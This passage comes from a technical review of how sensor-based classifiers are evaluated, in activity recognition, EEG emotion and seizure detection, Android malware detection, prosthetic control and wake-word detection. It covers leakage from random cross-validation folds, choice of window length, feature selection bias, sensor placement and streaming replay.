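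They considered leave-one-subject-out cross-validation but chose random folds because they were comparing window lengths, and the literature they cited recommends random folds for choosing between models and leave-one-subject-out for estimating error. If leakage raised the score equally at every window length, the ranking would stay the same. Repeating the procedure 100 times does not show whether the increase is equal, because repetition averages out random differences between shuffles, while leakage occurs in all of them.

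In *Subject Cross Validation in Human Activity Recognition*, Dehghani, Glatard and Shihab scored classifiers on the same recordings twice, once with random folds and once leaving out one person at a time. Splitting by person lowered the F1 scores of nearest neighbours and decision trees by about 10% on average. With overlapping windows, which started every 0.2 seconds, the drop was 16%. The scores of naive Bayes and nearest centroid hardly changed.

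Dehghani and colleagues got a peak F1 of 0.96 for nearest neighbours with random folds and 0.89 when they tested on new people, a drop of 7 points. The drop looks like 10 points if the starting figure is the 0.99 that Banos reported for random folds. Dehghani and colleagues calculated F1 over all classes together, which for this task equals accuracy, so errors rose from about 4 windows in 100 to 11. Nearest neighbours scored highest of the four classifiers with both kinds of split.

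Dehghani and colleagues did not reproduce all of Banos's results. Their naive Bayes classifier reached an F1 of 0.71, compared with the roughly 0.91 they read from Banos's graph, and nearest centroid reached 0.60 instead of 0.88. They suggest that different settings and a different way of calculating F1 may be responsible. These gaps are larger than the effect of the split, but they don't undermine the main comparison, because Dehghani and colleagues used the same code for both splits.

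Developers often train on overlapping windows to get more examples from the same recording. With random folds, overlap seemed to improve nearest neighbours and trees by about 10%, but this apparent benefit came from leakage. Overlap gave no improvement when the data were split by person, even though it produced almost nine times as many windows.

### How random folds can choose the wrong window length

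A developer who knows that a score is inflated can discount it. Inflation that differs between designs does more damage, because it can lead the developer to build the wrong one. The clearest example comes from brain signals.

Keelawat, Thammasan and colleagues (2019), in *Spatiotemporal Emotion Recognition using Deep CNN Based on EEG during Music Listening*, tried to recognise emotions from the electroencephalogram (EEG), the electrical activity of the brain measured at the scalp. Twelve male students each listened to 16 pieces of music with their eyes closed while 12 electrodes recorded their EEG. They then heard the same pieces again and clicked continuously on a chart to show how aroused they had felt and how positive the feeling was. The researchers cut the recordings into non-overlapping windows of 1 to 10 seconds and trained four neural networks of different depths to label each window.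 For the smallest network, deciding between high and low arousal, the accuracies were:

| Window | Random ten-fold | Leave-one-subject-out | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 75.5% | 52.0% | 23.5 points |
| 2 s | 66.7% | 51.2% | 15.5 points |
| 3 s | 61.6% | 53.3% | 8.3 points |
| 5 s | 60.8% | 58.3% | 2.5 points |
| 8 s | 59.7% | 57.6% | 2.1 points |
| 10 s | 58.0% | 56.0% | 2.0 points |

A developer relying on random folds would choose the 1-second window and expect 75.5% accuracy. On a new person, that network would be right 52.0% of the time, little better than a coin toss. A developer using leave-one-subject-out would choose the 5-second window instead. The other three networks show the same pattern. As the window lengthens, their random-fold scores fall from about 78% to 59%, while their leave-one-subject-out scores rise unevenly from about 52% to 57%.

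Longer windows have less noisy features, as probability theory predicts, so accuracy on new people tends to rise. Lengthening the window from 1 to 10 seconds raised it by 4 points, but the inflation from leakage shrank by 21.5 points, so the random-fold score fell by 17.5. Leakage inflates the score more with 1-second windows because each test window has training neighbours centred only a second away, and the network has ten times as many windows from which to learn each listener's individual patterns. Keelawat and colleagues give a similar explanation, adding that a longer window may smooth out differences between people.

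The rise in scores on new people may partly come from networks that had stopped distinguishing between classes. In the parallel task of telling positive from negative feelings, two of the four networks had the same leave-one-subject-out accuracy at 8 seconds, 73.343332%, and two had identical scores at 9 seconds. That would happen if they gave every window the same label. The study also reports the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is supposed to account for unequal classes, but the reported values equal twice the accuracy minus one, so they cannot rule this out. The collapse of the random-fold advantage does not depend on whether this happened.

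In the fitness recordings, however, Dehghani and colleagues found that the best window length barely changed when they split the data by person. Nearest neighbours and trees still did best with very short windows, and no classifier gained much beyond 1 second. So Banos's preference for short windows did not come only from random folds. One likely reason is that nine sensors capture the posture of the whole body at any moment, which already gives a lot of information about the exercise. By contrast, *Towards Field-Deployable Wearable IMU Systems for Occupational Activity Recognition* used three sensors on construction workers and found that all six classifiers it tested improved on new people as windows grew from 2 to 10 seconds.

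With overlapping windows and random folds, nearest neighbours and trees instead scored better as windows got longer, and the gap between the two splits widened. When Dehghani and colleagues split by person, the same classifiers again scored better with short windows. The cause is the fixed stride of 0.2 seconds, which makes adjacent windows more alike as they get longer. A window of 0.25 seconds shares 20% of its readings with the next one, while a window of 7 seconds shares 97%. Without overlap, adjacent windows get closer together in time as they get shorter. Random folds can therefore lead a developer to choose a window that is too short or too long, depending on the stride.

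### How common random splits are

Tello and colleagues list 18 activity-recognition studies from 2017 to 2023 that combined sliding windows with random splits. In one of them, Li and colleagues moved a 3-second window forward in 0.02-second steps, so neighbouring windows shared more than 99% of their readings. The practice persisted in well-regarded journals, but the list can't be used to estimate how common it was, because Tello and colleagues collected only studies that had the problem.

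Saeb and colleagues found that 28 of 62 studies (45%) that used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes had split their data by record, so the same person could appear in both the training and test data. The median error was 5.6% in those studies and 13.0% in studies that split by person. The studies addressed different problems, so the split may not explain the whole difference. Other researchers cited both groups about equally often, which suggests that the choice of split had little effect on a study's reputation.

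Later reviews suggest that the problem remains. *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data* names two studies that pooled everyone's data and split it into folds at random. In *Passive Sensing for Mental Health Monitoring Using Machine Learning*, 19 of 42 studies used k-fold cross-validation, which may or may not have kept each person's data in a single fold, and only one tested its classifier on an external dataset.

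To measure the effect directly, Tello and colleagues scored three public datasets both ways. The figures are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class:

| Dataset | Kept together in the second split | Random split | Grouped split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan (sensors in a home) | Days | 92.9% | 60.1% |
| PAMAP2 (worn sensors, 9 people) | People | 90.9% | 85.5% |
| MHEALTH (worn sensors, 10 people) | People | 97.6% | 85.5% |

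The two drops for worn sensors are rough estimates, since each grouped test set contained only two people. The Milan result is more informative because both splits used the same home, and the second differed only in keeping whole days together. The drop therefore can't be put down to differences in how people move, which is how researchers often explain a drop under leave-one-subject-out. Each window covered 30 sensor events and started one event after the previous window, so consecutive windows shared 29 events.

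Milan also includes a background class, "other", which made up about a third of the data. The classifier labelled 94% of it correctly with the random split and 32% with whole days held out. In a device that raises an alarm for certain activities, many of those mistakes would be false alarms, and the random split would have hidden nearly all of them.

*Towards Field-Deployable Wearable IMU Systems for Occupational Activity Recognition* also compares its results with published ones. It uses recordings of 13 people performing 16 construction tasks in a laboratory. Earlier studies of the same recordings reported accuracies up to 99.9%, but most did not establish that the people in the test set were absent from training. With leave-one-subject-out cross-validation and 5-second windows, the best classifier's accuracy averaged 77.5% and ranged from 61.9% to 88.7% across individuals.

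Leakage probably does not account for the whole gap between 77.5% and the headline figures, because the earlier studies used different classifiers. A deep network that Mekruksavanich and Jitpattanakul tested on this dataset in 2025 reached 91.2% under strict leave-one-subject-out cross-validation. The range of error rates between workers, from 11% to 38%, may matter more to a developer than either average, because each user experiences only their own error rate.

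### Training on data from the future

Splitting by person does not account for changes over time. Lee's networks lost more than 30 points when classifying a later round of gestures from the same man. Malware detection is a larger example, because attackers keep writing new programs to get past existing detectors.

In *Large-Scale Machine Learning-based Malware Detection*, Allix, Bissyandé and colleagues (2014) built detectors for malicious Android apps and tested them in 960 configurations and repetitions. Their smaller set combined more than 1,200 known malicious apps with between 620 and 3,500 harmless ones. Median precision was 0.94 in ten-fold cross-validation on this set. When they trained on the whole set and tested on the rest of their collection of some 52,000 apps from Google's store, median precision fell to 0.11.

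The larger set in the second test also had a different source and a much smaller share of malware, so the drop does not measure the effect of time alone. If a detector had a precision of 0.94 and a sensitivity of 90% on a balanced set, its precision would fall to about 0.14 on a set with 1% malware, even with the same error rates. But the smaller share of malware is unlikely to be the only cause. A detector with a precision of 0.11 that still caught 90% of malicious apps would have an F1 score of about 0.2. Allix and colleagues found values close to zero, which suggests that sensitivity fell as well.

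Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) separate the two causes in *TESSERACT*. They use the term spatial bias for a test set with an unrealistic share of malware, and temporal bias for training on apps newer than those in the test set. Random folds cause temporal bias. Suppose a new family of malware appears in August. The shuffle puts some of its members in the training data and others in the test data, and the detector recognises the second group by its resemblance to the first. A detector in use in August would have had no examples of the family to learn from.

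Their shorter paper, *Enabling Fair ML Evaluations for Security* (2018), comes closer to isolating the effect of time. Pendlebury and colleagues took 50,000 Android apps from 2015 and 2016, 10% of them malware to match the share they expected in the real world. They trained two classifiers on the 2015 apps and tested them on each month of 2016. Ten-fold cross-validation overestimated the F1 scores of both. Over the year, the classifiers got worse at detecting malware but still performed well on harmless apps. The extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), reports that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

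People's movements change more slowly than malware, and no adversary is driving the change, so these results are weak evidence of how fast a fall detector would decline. But a random split has the same flaw whenever volunteers record data over several weeks.

### When to split by person

Saeb and colleagues ran an experiment to support their rule that the test should match the intended use. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on phone recordings of 30 people doing six activities. With random folds, the error was about 2% whether the data came from two people or thirty. With a split by person, the error was 27% when the classifier was trained on one person and about 7% when it was trained on 29. Because the random-fold error didn't fall with fifteen times as many people, it probably doesn't measure how well the classifier works on new people.

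For medical diagnosis, they describe another kind of leakage, which doesn't require neighbouring windows. Suppose two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Slow walking is a weak sign of the disease, because one healthy person is slower than one of the patients. A classifier tested on people it has not seen would be right about half the time. But if each person is recorded ten times and the recordings are split at random, the classifier can score 100% by identifying each person from their exact speed and giving the diagnosis it learned for that person. For example, it can learn that anyone walking at exactly 0.4 metres per second is healthy.

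Little, who reviewed the paper, disputes its remedy in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies*. Cross-validation theory assumes that training and test data are independent and come from the same distribution. Little argues that data can cluster by person even when successive observations don't depend on each other. In that case, a random split satisfies both assumptions, while a split by person violates the second, because data from the person left out have a different distribution from everyone else's. As evidence, Little cites voice measurements from people with Parkinson's disease, in which the correlation between one person's successive recordings averaged only 0.06.

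Little also objects that leaving out a person may remove part of the pattern the classifier needed to learn, so a poor score may reflect missing training data. Splitting by subject doesn't remove other confounds either. If all the healthy volunteers are younger than the patients, a classifier can score well on a leave-one-subject-out test by detecting age. Little suggests running both kinds of split, treating a large difference between the scores as a warning that the classifier may be identifying people, and then removing the cause.

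Saeb and colleagues reply that a diagnostic tool will be used on new patients, so it should be tested on new patients. With random folds and a small group, they say, one could diagnose Parkinson's disease from nose length. They would like to bet against the shares of any start-up that relies on such scores.

For a device sold to strangers, Saeb and colleagues have the stronger case. A new wearer's data does have a different distribution from the volunteers' data, and the developer needs to know how much that difference raises the error. The low correlation in Little's voice data also doesn't carry over to sliding windows, because windows that overlap by half are correlated even if the signal is pure noise. But Little's point about missing training data is fair, and Saeb's results support it, since the error fell from 27% to 7% as more people were added to the training set. A leave-one-subject-out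 score from 20 volunteers may underestimate how well a product trained on 2,000 will perform.

Little is also right that splitting by person is not always appropriate. Many devices are trained on data from their owner. A prosthetic hand needs recordings from the arm that will control it, and a wristband could be trained on its wearer walking, sitting and climbing stairs on the first day. Dehghani and colleagues acknowledge that leave-one-subject-out would underestimate the accuracy of such a device. Keelawat and colleagues suggest that random ten-fold suits classifiers for known users, but Saeb and colleagues call for time-ordered validation instead, as does their other reviewer, Varoquaux.

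The occupational study tried this kind of calibration on the four workers with the lowest scores. Without any of their own data in training, the classifier averaged 68.4% on them. After the researchers added the first 30% of each worker's recordings of each task, it averaged 85.2% on the remainder. For those workers, adding a little personal data made more difference than the choice among the six classifiers, whose averages differed by less than 7 points. However, the dataset holds only about a minute of each task per worker, so the classifier was calibrated on about 20 seconds and tested on the next 40. Developers would need recordings from another day to find out whether the calibration still works after the worker has taken the sensors off and put them back on.

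## Experiments that vary the window length and the features

Developers usually choose a window length and features by trying several combinations and keeping the one that scores best. In the Gaussian example, false alarms fell steeply as the window grew, but detection collapsed once the window was much longer than the event. Experiments on real recordings show a similar trade-off, but the useful window length varies from a fifth of a second for muscle signals to ten minutes or more for computer logs.

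### Activities that last for minutes

In *Complex Human Activity Recognition Using Smartphone and Wrist-Worn Motion Sensors* (2016), Shoaib, Bosch and colleagues had ten men each wear one phone on the wrist and carry another in a trouser pocket, and recorded 13 activities. They cut the recordings into windows of 2 to 30 seconds without overlap and computed only the mean and standard deviation of each signal. With a naive Bayes classifier and the wrist phone's accelerometer and gyroscope (a sensor that measures rotation), the F1 score for smoking rose from 51% with 2-second windows to 85% at 10 seconds and 95% at 30. The scores for eating, drinking coffee and giving a talk rose similarly.

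These activities include pauses. A smoker just stands between puffs, so a 2-second window from that pause contains only standing but is labeled "smoking". The classifier mostly confused smoking with standing, and eating with sitting. A 30-second window is much more likely to include a puff or a spoonful. Longer windows also improved recognition of stair climbing for a similar reason, because the men took two to five level steps on each floor and the labels counted those steps as stairs.

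Jogging, cycling and typing already scored 93% to 96% with 2-second windows, so they had little to gain from longer ones. A few of the simple activities got worse with longer windows. Shoaib and colleagues suspect the cause is stray hand movements, which can shift the mean and standard deviation of a whole window. If someone scratches their head while sitting, the classifier may get 30 seconds wrong instead of 2.

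Pulse data show a similar pattern on a shorter time scale. In *Exploring the Possibility of Photoplethysmography-Based Human Activity Recognition Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2024) clipped an optical pulse sensor to the index fingers of 40 people and trained a network to distinguish lying down, sitting, using stairs, walking and running. They tested windows of 2 to 20 seconds, always on people who were not in the training data. Accuracy was 87.4% at 2 seconds and 90.2% at 4, and levelled off at about 95% from 10 seconds. Over an hour of non-overlapping windows, the 2-second classifier makes 1,800 decisions and gets about 226 wrong, while the 10-second one makes 360 and gets about 17 wrong.

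For computer logs, the useful window is measured in minutes. Giovanini, Ceschin and colleagues (2021), in *Online Binary Models are Promising for Distinguishing Temporally Consistent Computer Usage Profiles*, recorded the programs, web domains, clicks and keystrokes of 31 people for eight weeks. For each person they trained a classifier to decide whether a window of activity belonged to that person, which could help a computer notice that someone else has taken over after the login. The classifiers learned from the first seven days and were then tested on the remaining weeks. The table gives average F1 scores for a random forest and for a linear classifier:

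| Window | Random forest | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 min | 75.9% | 76.0% |
| 2 min | 83.1% | 83.9% |
| 5 min | 90.7% | 89.9% |
| 10 min | 92.3% | 90.4% |
| 30 min | 94.4% | 89.6% |
| 60 min | 95.0% | 88.1% |

The random forest gained 16 points when the window grew from 1 to 10 minutes but less than 3 points after that, and the linear classifier got worse. Such a small gain makes a 60-minute window hard to justify. A classifier tends to notice a change when about half the window is new, so an intruder would have roughly 30 minutes at the keyboard, compared with 5 for a 10-minute window.

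None of these three experiments tested windows that contain a change of activity or user. Shoaib and Ryu recorded each activity separately, and Giovanini asked people not to share their computers, so no window included a switch from an owner to an intruder. In a continuous stream, longer windows mix activities more often and delay the classifier's response to a change. All three experiments therefore make long windows look better than they would be in use.

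### How random folds flatter short windows

Random folds can have the opposite bias. They made 1-second windows look best for the brain signals in Keelawat's study, though they barely affected the best window length for the fitness recordings in Banos's study.

Shoaib and colleagues ran ten-fold cross-validation with and without shuffling. With shuffling, scores were higher for almost every activity, and longer windows raised the scores of simple activities little or not at all, because those scores were already high at 2 seconds. A developer who used only the shuffled folds would conclude that short windows barely reduce the scores for those activities. Longer windows improved the scores for smoking and eating with both methods.

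Even the unshuffled folds did not test smoking on new people. Only six of the men smoked, and each contributed five minutes of data, so a tenth of the smoking data is three minutes. Because the data was ordered by person, no fold could hold all of one man's cigarette, and the classifier always trained on part of the cigarette it was tested on. The 95% is therefore weak evidence of how well the classifier would recognise a stranger smoking.

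Giovanini and colleagues avoided random folds, but one of their results may contain another kind of leakage. They tested classifiers that learned from each window right after classifying it, and the best of these reached an F1 score of 99.9%. A new ten-minute window started every minute, so successive windows shared nine minutes of data. If the classifier received the windows in that order, it had usually just been trained on the correct label for most of the next window's data. A live system would not be given that label, because its task is to identify the user.

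### Muscle signals and the cost of delay

A prosthetic hand has to respond too quickly to use a ten-second window. Classifiers of muscle signals usually use a window of 150 to 250 ms, a range that comes from a 2011 study in which Smith and colleagues weighed classification error against the delay that a longer window adds.

*Dual Window Pattern Recognition Classifier for Improved Partial-Hand Prosthesis Control* (Earley, Hargrove and Kuiken, 2016) describes a way to use two window lengths in one device. The researchers first tested windows of 100 to 500 ms on recordings from 14 people with intact hands, training the classifier on some repetitions of each movement and testing it on others. The classifier made fewer errors with longer windows, and the advantage grew with the number of grasps it had to choose from.

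A powered partial-hand prosthesis has to open fully before it can change its grasp. While the hand is open, the controller must choose among all the grasps, and if it chooses the wrong one, the user has to open the hand again and start over. Once the hand has begun to close, the controller only has to decide between opening, closing and doing nothing. Earley and colleagues used a 500 ms window for choosing the grasp and a 200 ms window for holding it.

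Nine people with intact hands and two with partial-hand amputations then used the controller to operate a virtual hand. Among the nine, the two-length controller selected the right grasp 270 ms sooner on average than one with a fixed 250 ms window, and closed the hand 120 ms sooner. The number of tasks that ran out of time did not differ significantly between the controllers. There were too few results from the two amputees to tell which controller was better.

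Smoothing helped more than changing the window length. Majority voting shortened the time to the right grasp by 990 ms, and briefly freezing the open hand until the classifier had settled on a grasp shortened it by 750 ms. Both methods delay the start of a grasp, but they saved time overall by preventing wrong ones. Farrell and Weir's 100 ms limit is therefore too strict for the choice of a grasp, where an error delays the hand far more than a slower decision does.

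### Features that identify the person or the phone

Changing the window length cannot fix some problems with features. For example, a feature can identify the person or device that made a recording rather than what was happening.

The computer logs show how much of this information a dataset can hold. Giovanini and colleagues listed the ten most useful features for recognising each user and found that 177 of the 186 distinct features were web domains. Such features are ideal for checking a user's identity, but they would mislead a malware detector trained on the same logs. If only three of the 31 computers were infected, a news site that the owner of one of them reads every morning would predict infection very well, and the classifier would score higher in cross-validation with random folds by using it.

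Panman de Wit, van der Ham and Bucur (2021), in *Dynamic Detection of Mobile Malware Using Smartphone Data and Machine Learning*, compared familiar phones with new ones. They used a year of readings from 47 volunteers' phones, which ran a different trojan almost every month (a trojan is a program that looks useful but also does harm). One set of features described the whole phone, such as its processor load, memory use and battery. The other described only the trojan app. They scored the classifiers on a random sample of the data and then on phones that were not in the training data. AdaBoost, in the table, builds a strong classifier from many weak ones:

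| Classifier and features | F1, random sample | F1, new phones |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, whole phone | 0.422 | 0.249 |
| Random forest, trojan app only | 0.730 | 0.562 |
| AdaBoost, whole phone | 0.226 | 0.207 |
| AdaBoost, trojan app only | 0.595 | 0.583 |

With the random sample, the random forest looks much better than AdaBoost. On new phones, that lead disappears when the classifiers use the app features. Random forests can store a lot of detail about individual phones, which may explain why the random forest's performance fell more.

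The random forest with app features scored lower almost entirely because it raised more false alarms. Its false-negative rate barely changed, from 34.6% to 36.2%, but its false-positive rate rose from 1.3% to 5.7%. A developer who estimated the number of false alarms from the random sample would expect fewer than a quarter of the real number.

All 47 phones were Samsung Galaxy S5s, so this drop reflects different owners and installed apps, not different hardware. The task was also easier than real detection. Panman de Wit and colleagues knew which app was the trojan, so the classifier only had to separate the trojan's malicious actions from its harmless ones. A detector in use would have to examine every app on the phone, and each could cause a false alarm.

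Developers can check for this problem by training a second classifier to identify the person or phone from the same features. If the second classifier does this easily, the main one could be using identity as a shortcut, and its score from random folds is unreliable.

### Features that need the whole recording

Some features work offline only because the researcher has the complete recording. Suppose volunteers walk, run and fall onto a mat for 20 minutes, and the researcher divides every reading by the standard deviation of the whole recording, which is 0.5 g (1 g is the acceleration due to gravity). The classifier learns that a jolt above four standard deviations, or 2 g, is a fall. On a live wristband whose wearer has spent the last half hour at a desk, the standard deviation might be 0.05 g. Four standard deviations would then be 0.2 g, and reaching for a cup could set off the alarm.

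*REFIT* (Tang, 2026) simulated people putting their sensors back on in a different orientation, then corrected the signal using the wearer's own unlabelled data. The correction estimated how each sensor had turned and recalculated the constants that the network uses to rescale its signals. In one dataset, the corrected network was 85.1% accurate when the correction used 256 windows drawn at random from the whole recording, but only 50.1% accurate when it used 256 consecutive windows, about 21 minutes of data, which covered only a few activities. Some of the loss may come from misjudging the orientation rather than from the rescaling, but a live device would have both problems.

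Filters can also depend on later readings. A half-second moving average centred on each reading uses the quarter-second of data after it. On a live device, the developer can either wait for those readings, which adds 250 ms to every decision, or average only past readings, which shifts each peak later and may push it into the next window. A 250 ms delay hardly matters for a fall alarm, but it is more than twice the 100 ms that Farrell and Weir allow for a prosthesis.

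The problem is less obvious with text features. Giovanini and colleagues weighted each web domain with TF-IDF, a score that rises with the number of times a word appears in one text and falls with the number of texts that contain it. If a researcher computes these weights over all eight weeks, visits in the last week affect the features of the first. This can't happen on a device in real time, because it can only count the visits it has recorded so far.

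### Features that become unstable in short windows

Counting beats gives an imprecise heart rate when the window is short. With a steady pulse of 70 beats a minute, a 2-second window contains either two or three beats, depending on when it starts. Multiplying by 30 gives a heart rate of 60 or 90, so the feature jumps between those values even though the pulse is steady. A 10-second window contains 11 or 12 beats and gives 66 or 72. Ryu's network learned its own features, so nobody knows whether it counted beats, but any feature based on heart rate would have been far less reliable in its 2-second windows than in longer ones.

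The position of the highest peak in the frequency spectrum has the same weakness. In a 2-second window, the components are 0.5 Hz apart. If someone walks at 1.75 steps a second, the peak lies midway between the components at 1.5 and 2.0 Hz, and a little noise can make either one higher. The feature then jumps by 30 steps a minute from one window to the next. In a 10-second window, the jump is only 6 steps a minute.

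Changing the window length can change what a feature measures, even if its definition stays the same. Shoaib and colleagues added five features to the mean and standard deviation, including the sum of the first ten Fourier coefficients. In a 2-second window, these coefficients cover frequencies up to about 5 Hz, which includes most of the rhythm of walking. In a 30-second window, they only cover frequencies up to about 0.3 Hz. This range excludes steps but could include the rhythm of lifting a spoon.

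The larger feature set helped most where the original one was weak. For the wrist phone's acceleration with gravity removed, it raised the scores by an average of 28%, and the gain grew with the window length. When the classifier also had the gyroscope, the average gain was only 5%. Richer features are more useful when the window is long enough to measure them well, so a developer should test window lengths and feature sets together.

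### Choosing features before cross-validation

A developer can also leak information before cross-validation begins by using all the labels to choose features. Ambroise and McLachlan described this mistake in 2002 in research that diagnosed cancer from the activity of thousands of genes.

An example with pure noise shows the size of the effect. Suppose we have 100 independent windows, 50 with falls and 50 without, and 1,000 features that are random numbers. For each feature, the difference between the two class averages has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/50} = 0.2$, in units of the feature's own standard deviation. With 1,000 features, some differences will be large by chance, and the ten largest average about 0.58. A nearest-centroid classifier that uses only those ten features would score roughly 80% in ten-fold cross-validation, but it would be right only half the time on new data.

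Cross-validation does not catch the error because the developer chose the features using data that included the test windows. To avoid this error, the developer must repeat the selection inside each fold, using only that fold's training data. In the example, the score would then fall to about 50%.

The bias depends on what share of the features the developer keeps and how much data there is. Alzaylaee, Yerima and Sezer (2017), in *Emulator vs Real Phone*, appear to have ranked their features on all their Android apps before setting a third aside for testing. The effect on their scores was probably slight, because they kept 100 of 178 features and had more than 1,700 apps, enough to keep chance differences small. Choosing ten features from thousands, with recordings from 20 volunteers, would be much riskier.

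For malware, feature selection should also use only apps older than those in the test. That requires dates, but Ceschin and colleagues point out that Drebin, a public collection of Android malware, does not record when each malicious app was found in the wild. Anyone who selects features on Drebin therefore risks using apps that appeared after those in the test.

### Malware features from an emulator and from a real phone

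Even well-chosen features can change when they are collected on a different machine. Researchers often collect malware features in an emulator, a program that imitates a phone on a computer. Alzaylaee and colleagues ran 1,222 malicious and 1,222 harmless apps for five minutes each in an emulator and again on a real phone. For each app, they recorded which of 178 system functions and events appeared in the log.

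The phone ran 94.3% of the apps successfully, compared with 70.5% for the emulator. The function that loads an app's native code, which runs directly on the processor, appeared in the logs for 209 apps on the phone and for none in the emulator.

These differences barely show in the classifiers' scores. On the apps that ran on both the emulator and the phone, a random forest had an F1 score of 0.919 with the emulator's features and 0.926 with the phone's, a difference of about four apps in a test set of about 570. But the scores exclude every app that failed to run. If we count those apps as missed and apply the random forest's sensitivity to the rest, the emulator system would catch about 70% of all the malware and the phone system about 92%.

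Alzaylaee and colleagues always trained and tested each classifier in the same environment, so they did not measure how well a classifier trained in an emulator works on a phone. One possible problem is that the native-code feature was zero for every app in the emulator, so a decision tree trained there could not have used it, however informative it might be on a phone.

### Different sensors and shifted positions

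Stisen and colleagues documented in 2015 that motion sensors in phones and watches differ in how they sample and respond. Tang imitated some of these differences by changing the sensitivity or the zero level of real recordings. On new people, networks that used a single sensor were 84.3% accurate with unaltered recordings, 39.8% with a changed sensitivity, and 33.7% with a shifted zero level. Recalculating the networks' internal scaling on the altered data raised accuracy to 80.1% and 86.0%, respectively. Tang chose the size of the changes, so these results show how much such differences can reduce accuracy but don't estimate the effect of a typical change of phone.

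The effect of turning a sensor is harder to correct. Suppose a phone in a pocket reads (0.1, −0.2, 1.0) g on its three axes. If the owner puts it back turned by 180 degrees about the second axis, it reads (−0.1, −0.2, −1.0) g for the same posture. Rescaling each axis separately cannot restore the direction of gravity that the classifier was trained on. Moving a watch to the other wrist has a similar effect, because the motion becomes a mirror image. In Tang's usual arrangement of the axes, the accelerometer readings change sign on one axis and the gyroscope readings on the other two.

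Tang tested this with five datasets that had sensors on both sides of the body. Networks trained on data from one side averaged 44.2% accuracy when tested on the other side of new people, ranging from 22.2% to 67.5% across the datasets. Reordering the axes and reversing their signs, without retraining, raised the average to 70.5%, so at least 26 points of the loss came from the axes. The rest could be due to testing on new people or to the left and right arms doing different things.

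Taking the sensors off and putting them back on can be just as damaging. In the fitness recordings that Banos had used, each person later repeated the exercises after attaching three of the nine sensors without guidance. Networks trained on the first recordings were 58.4% accurate on the second recordings of the same people, and 54.7% accurate on those of people who were not in the training data. Correcting the orientation and scaling raised these figures to 96.3% and 95.5%. In this dataset, the position of the sensors affected accuracy much more than whether the training data included the wearer. A calibration on the wearer's first day could therefore be of little use once the wearer has taken the device off to charge it and put it back on.

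Correcting the axes helps little if the sensor moves to a different part of the body, because an ankle, for example, moves differently from a wrist, and no rotation makes the two signals alike. In another of Tang's tests, accuracy after such a move was 25.7% with rescaling alone and 27.4% with both rescaling and axis correction.

### When richer features help

Extra features help in real use if they add information about the class that stays valid when conditions change. For example, the forearm muscles move the wrist as well as the fingers, so bending the wrist disturbs their signals. In the muscle experiment, Earley and colleagues added electrodes over the small muscles in the hand, whose signals are disturbed much less by wrist movement, and trained the classifier on data from many wrist positions. Together, these changes reduced the classification error by 35%. The comparison was offline,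 but it included the wrist movements that would cause trouble in daily life.

Adding sensors does not always help, even offline. With Shoaib's 2-second windows, adding the gyroscope to the wrist accelerometer improved the recognition of walking and stairs but lowered the score for smoking by 11%. The gyroscope alone scored only 40% for smoking, and naive Bayes uses every feature in its calculation, whether or not the feature is useful.

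Adding the pocket phone then raised the smoking score by 22%, but some of that gain might disappear outside the experiment. All the smokers stood, while everyone ate and drank coffee sitting down. A phone in the pocket measures the angle of the thigh, which separates smoking from the other two activities without any information about the hand. Shoaib and colleagues warn that a classifier trained on accelerometer data from people smoking while standing may not recognise smoking when they sit.

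The accelerometer did so well in their experiment mainly because it measures gravity, which also makes it so sensitive to a turned strap. Developers can remove gravity from the signal, or use only the magnitude of the acceleration, which is 1.02 g for the phone in the pocket whichever way round it is. The features then still work after a rotation, but they no longer distinguish sitting from standing. A wristband that relied on them could not detect the change in wrist angle after a fall, which is one of the better signs that the wearer is on the floor. To detect that change, it would have to work out its orientation again each time the wearer put it on.

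## Replaying continuous recordings as a stream

Once developers have chosen a window length, features and a threshold, they can use streaming replay to test the whole chain from sensor readings to alarms without asking anyone to wear the device. They feed the classifier a continuous recording not used in training, in time order, and apply the device's smoothing and alarm rules. This tests the classifier on changes of activity, badly placed windows and long stretches of background. Because the recording has a known length, developers can also measure false alarms per hour directly.

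### From a recording to a list of alarms

Suppose the wristband's developers have a ten-hour recording in which the wearer falls twice. The classifier makes 28,125 decisions and labels 23 windows as falls. The developers merge positive windows less than a minute apart into six alarms, since the wearer would experience each group as one alarm. They then match alarms to falls within a tolerance, say from one second before the impact to 20 seconds after it. One alarm starts three seconds after the first fall, and the other five match neither fall. The classifier therefore misses one of the two falls, detects the other after three seconds, and raises 0.5 false alarms an hour.

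These rules can change the score a good deal. *Objective evaluation metrics for automatic classification of EEG events* notes that sensitivity generally rises as the tolerance widens. For seizures, Dan and colleagues accept any alarm from 30 seconds before the seizure starts to 60 seconds after it ends. *RobustSeiz* (2026), a study of how recording conditions affect seizure detectors, points out that doctors consider a convulsive seizure lasting five minutes an emergency. An alarm in the fifth minute still counts as a hit, even though most of the time for treatment has passed. The study therefore reports delay separately, measured from the start of the seizure to the start of the earliest matching alarm.

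*EEGAgentBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on brain recordings, uses rules similar to Dan's and lets one alarm count as detecting several seizures. It also splits any alarm longer than five minutes, which prevents the worst abuse of this leniency. A detector that stays on for an hour therefore counts as 12 alarms. If that hour contains a single one-minute seizure, at most two of the alarms can match it, so at least ten are false.

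A replay is realistic only if every decision uses data that the device would already have. When Aderinola and colleagues replayed recordings of falls, they kept the highest-scoring window from each run of positives and measured the delay from the start of that window. A live device cannot identify the highest-scoring window until the run ends, or score a ten-second window until all ten seconds have been recorded. With windows of that length, the real delay would be at least ten seconds longer than the measured one.

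### Wake words in clips and in streams

In *Toward Elastic Speech Inference*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) built a wake-word detector from existing speech-recognition networks without retraining them. The detector averages the network's output over 40 recordings of the wake word and compares each new stretch of sound with that average. They tested it first on single-word clips of about one second, and then on a stream.

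In the streaming test, the detector scored a 1.5-second window every 0.1 seconds. Kim and colleagues merged successive windows that scored above the threshold into one detection. A new detection could begin only after the score had dropped below the threshold and at least one second had passed since the last detection. A detection counted as correct if it came between the start of the wake phrase and half a second after its end. They used separate validation streams to choose the threshold that missed the fewest wake phrases with at most 0.5 false alarms an hour, and kept that threshold for the test.

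They ran the smaller of their two networks, Moonshine, on the stream in its full form and in a compressed form:

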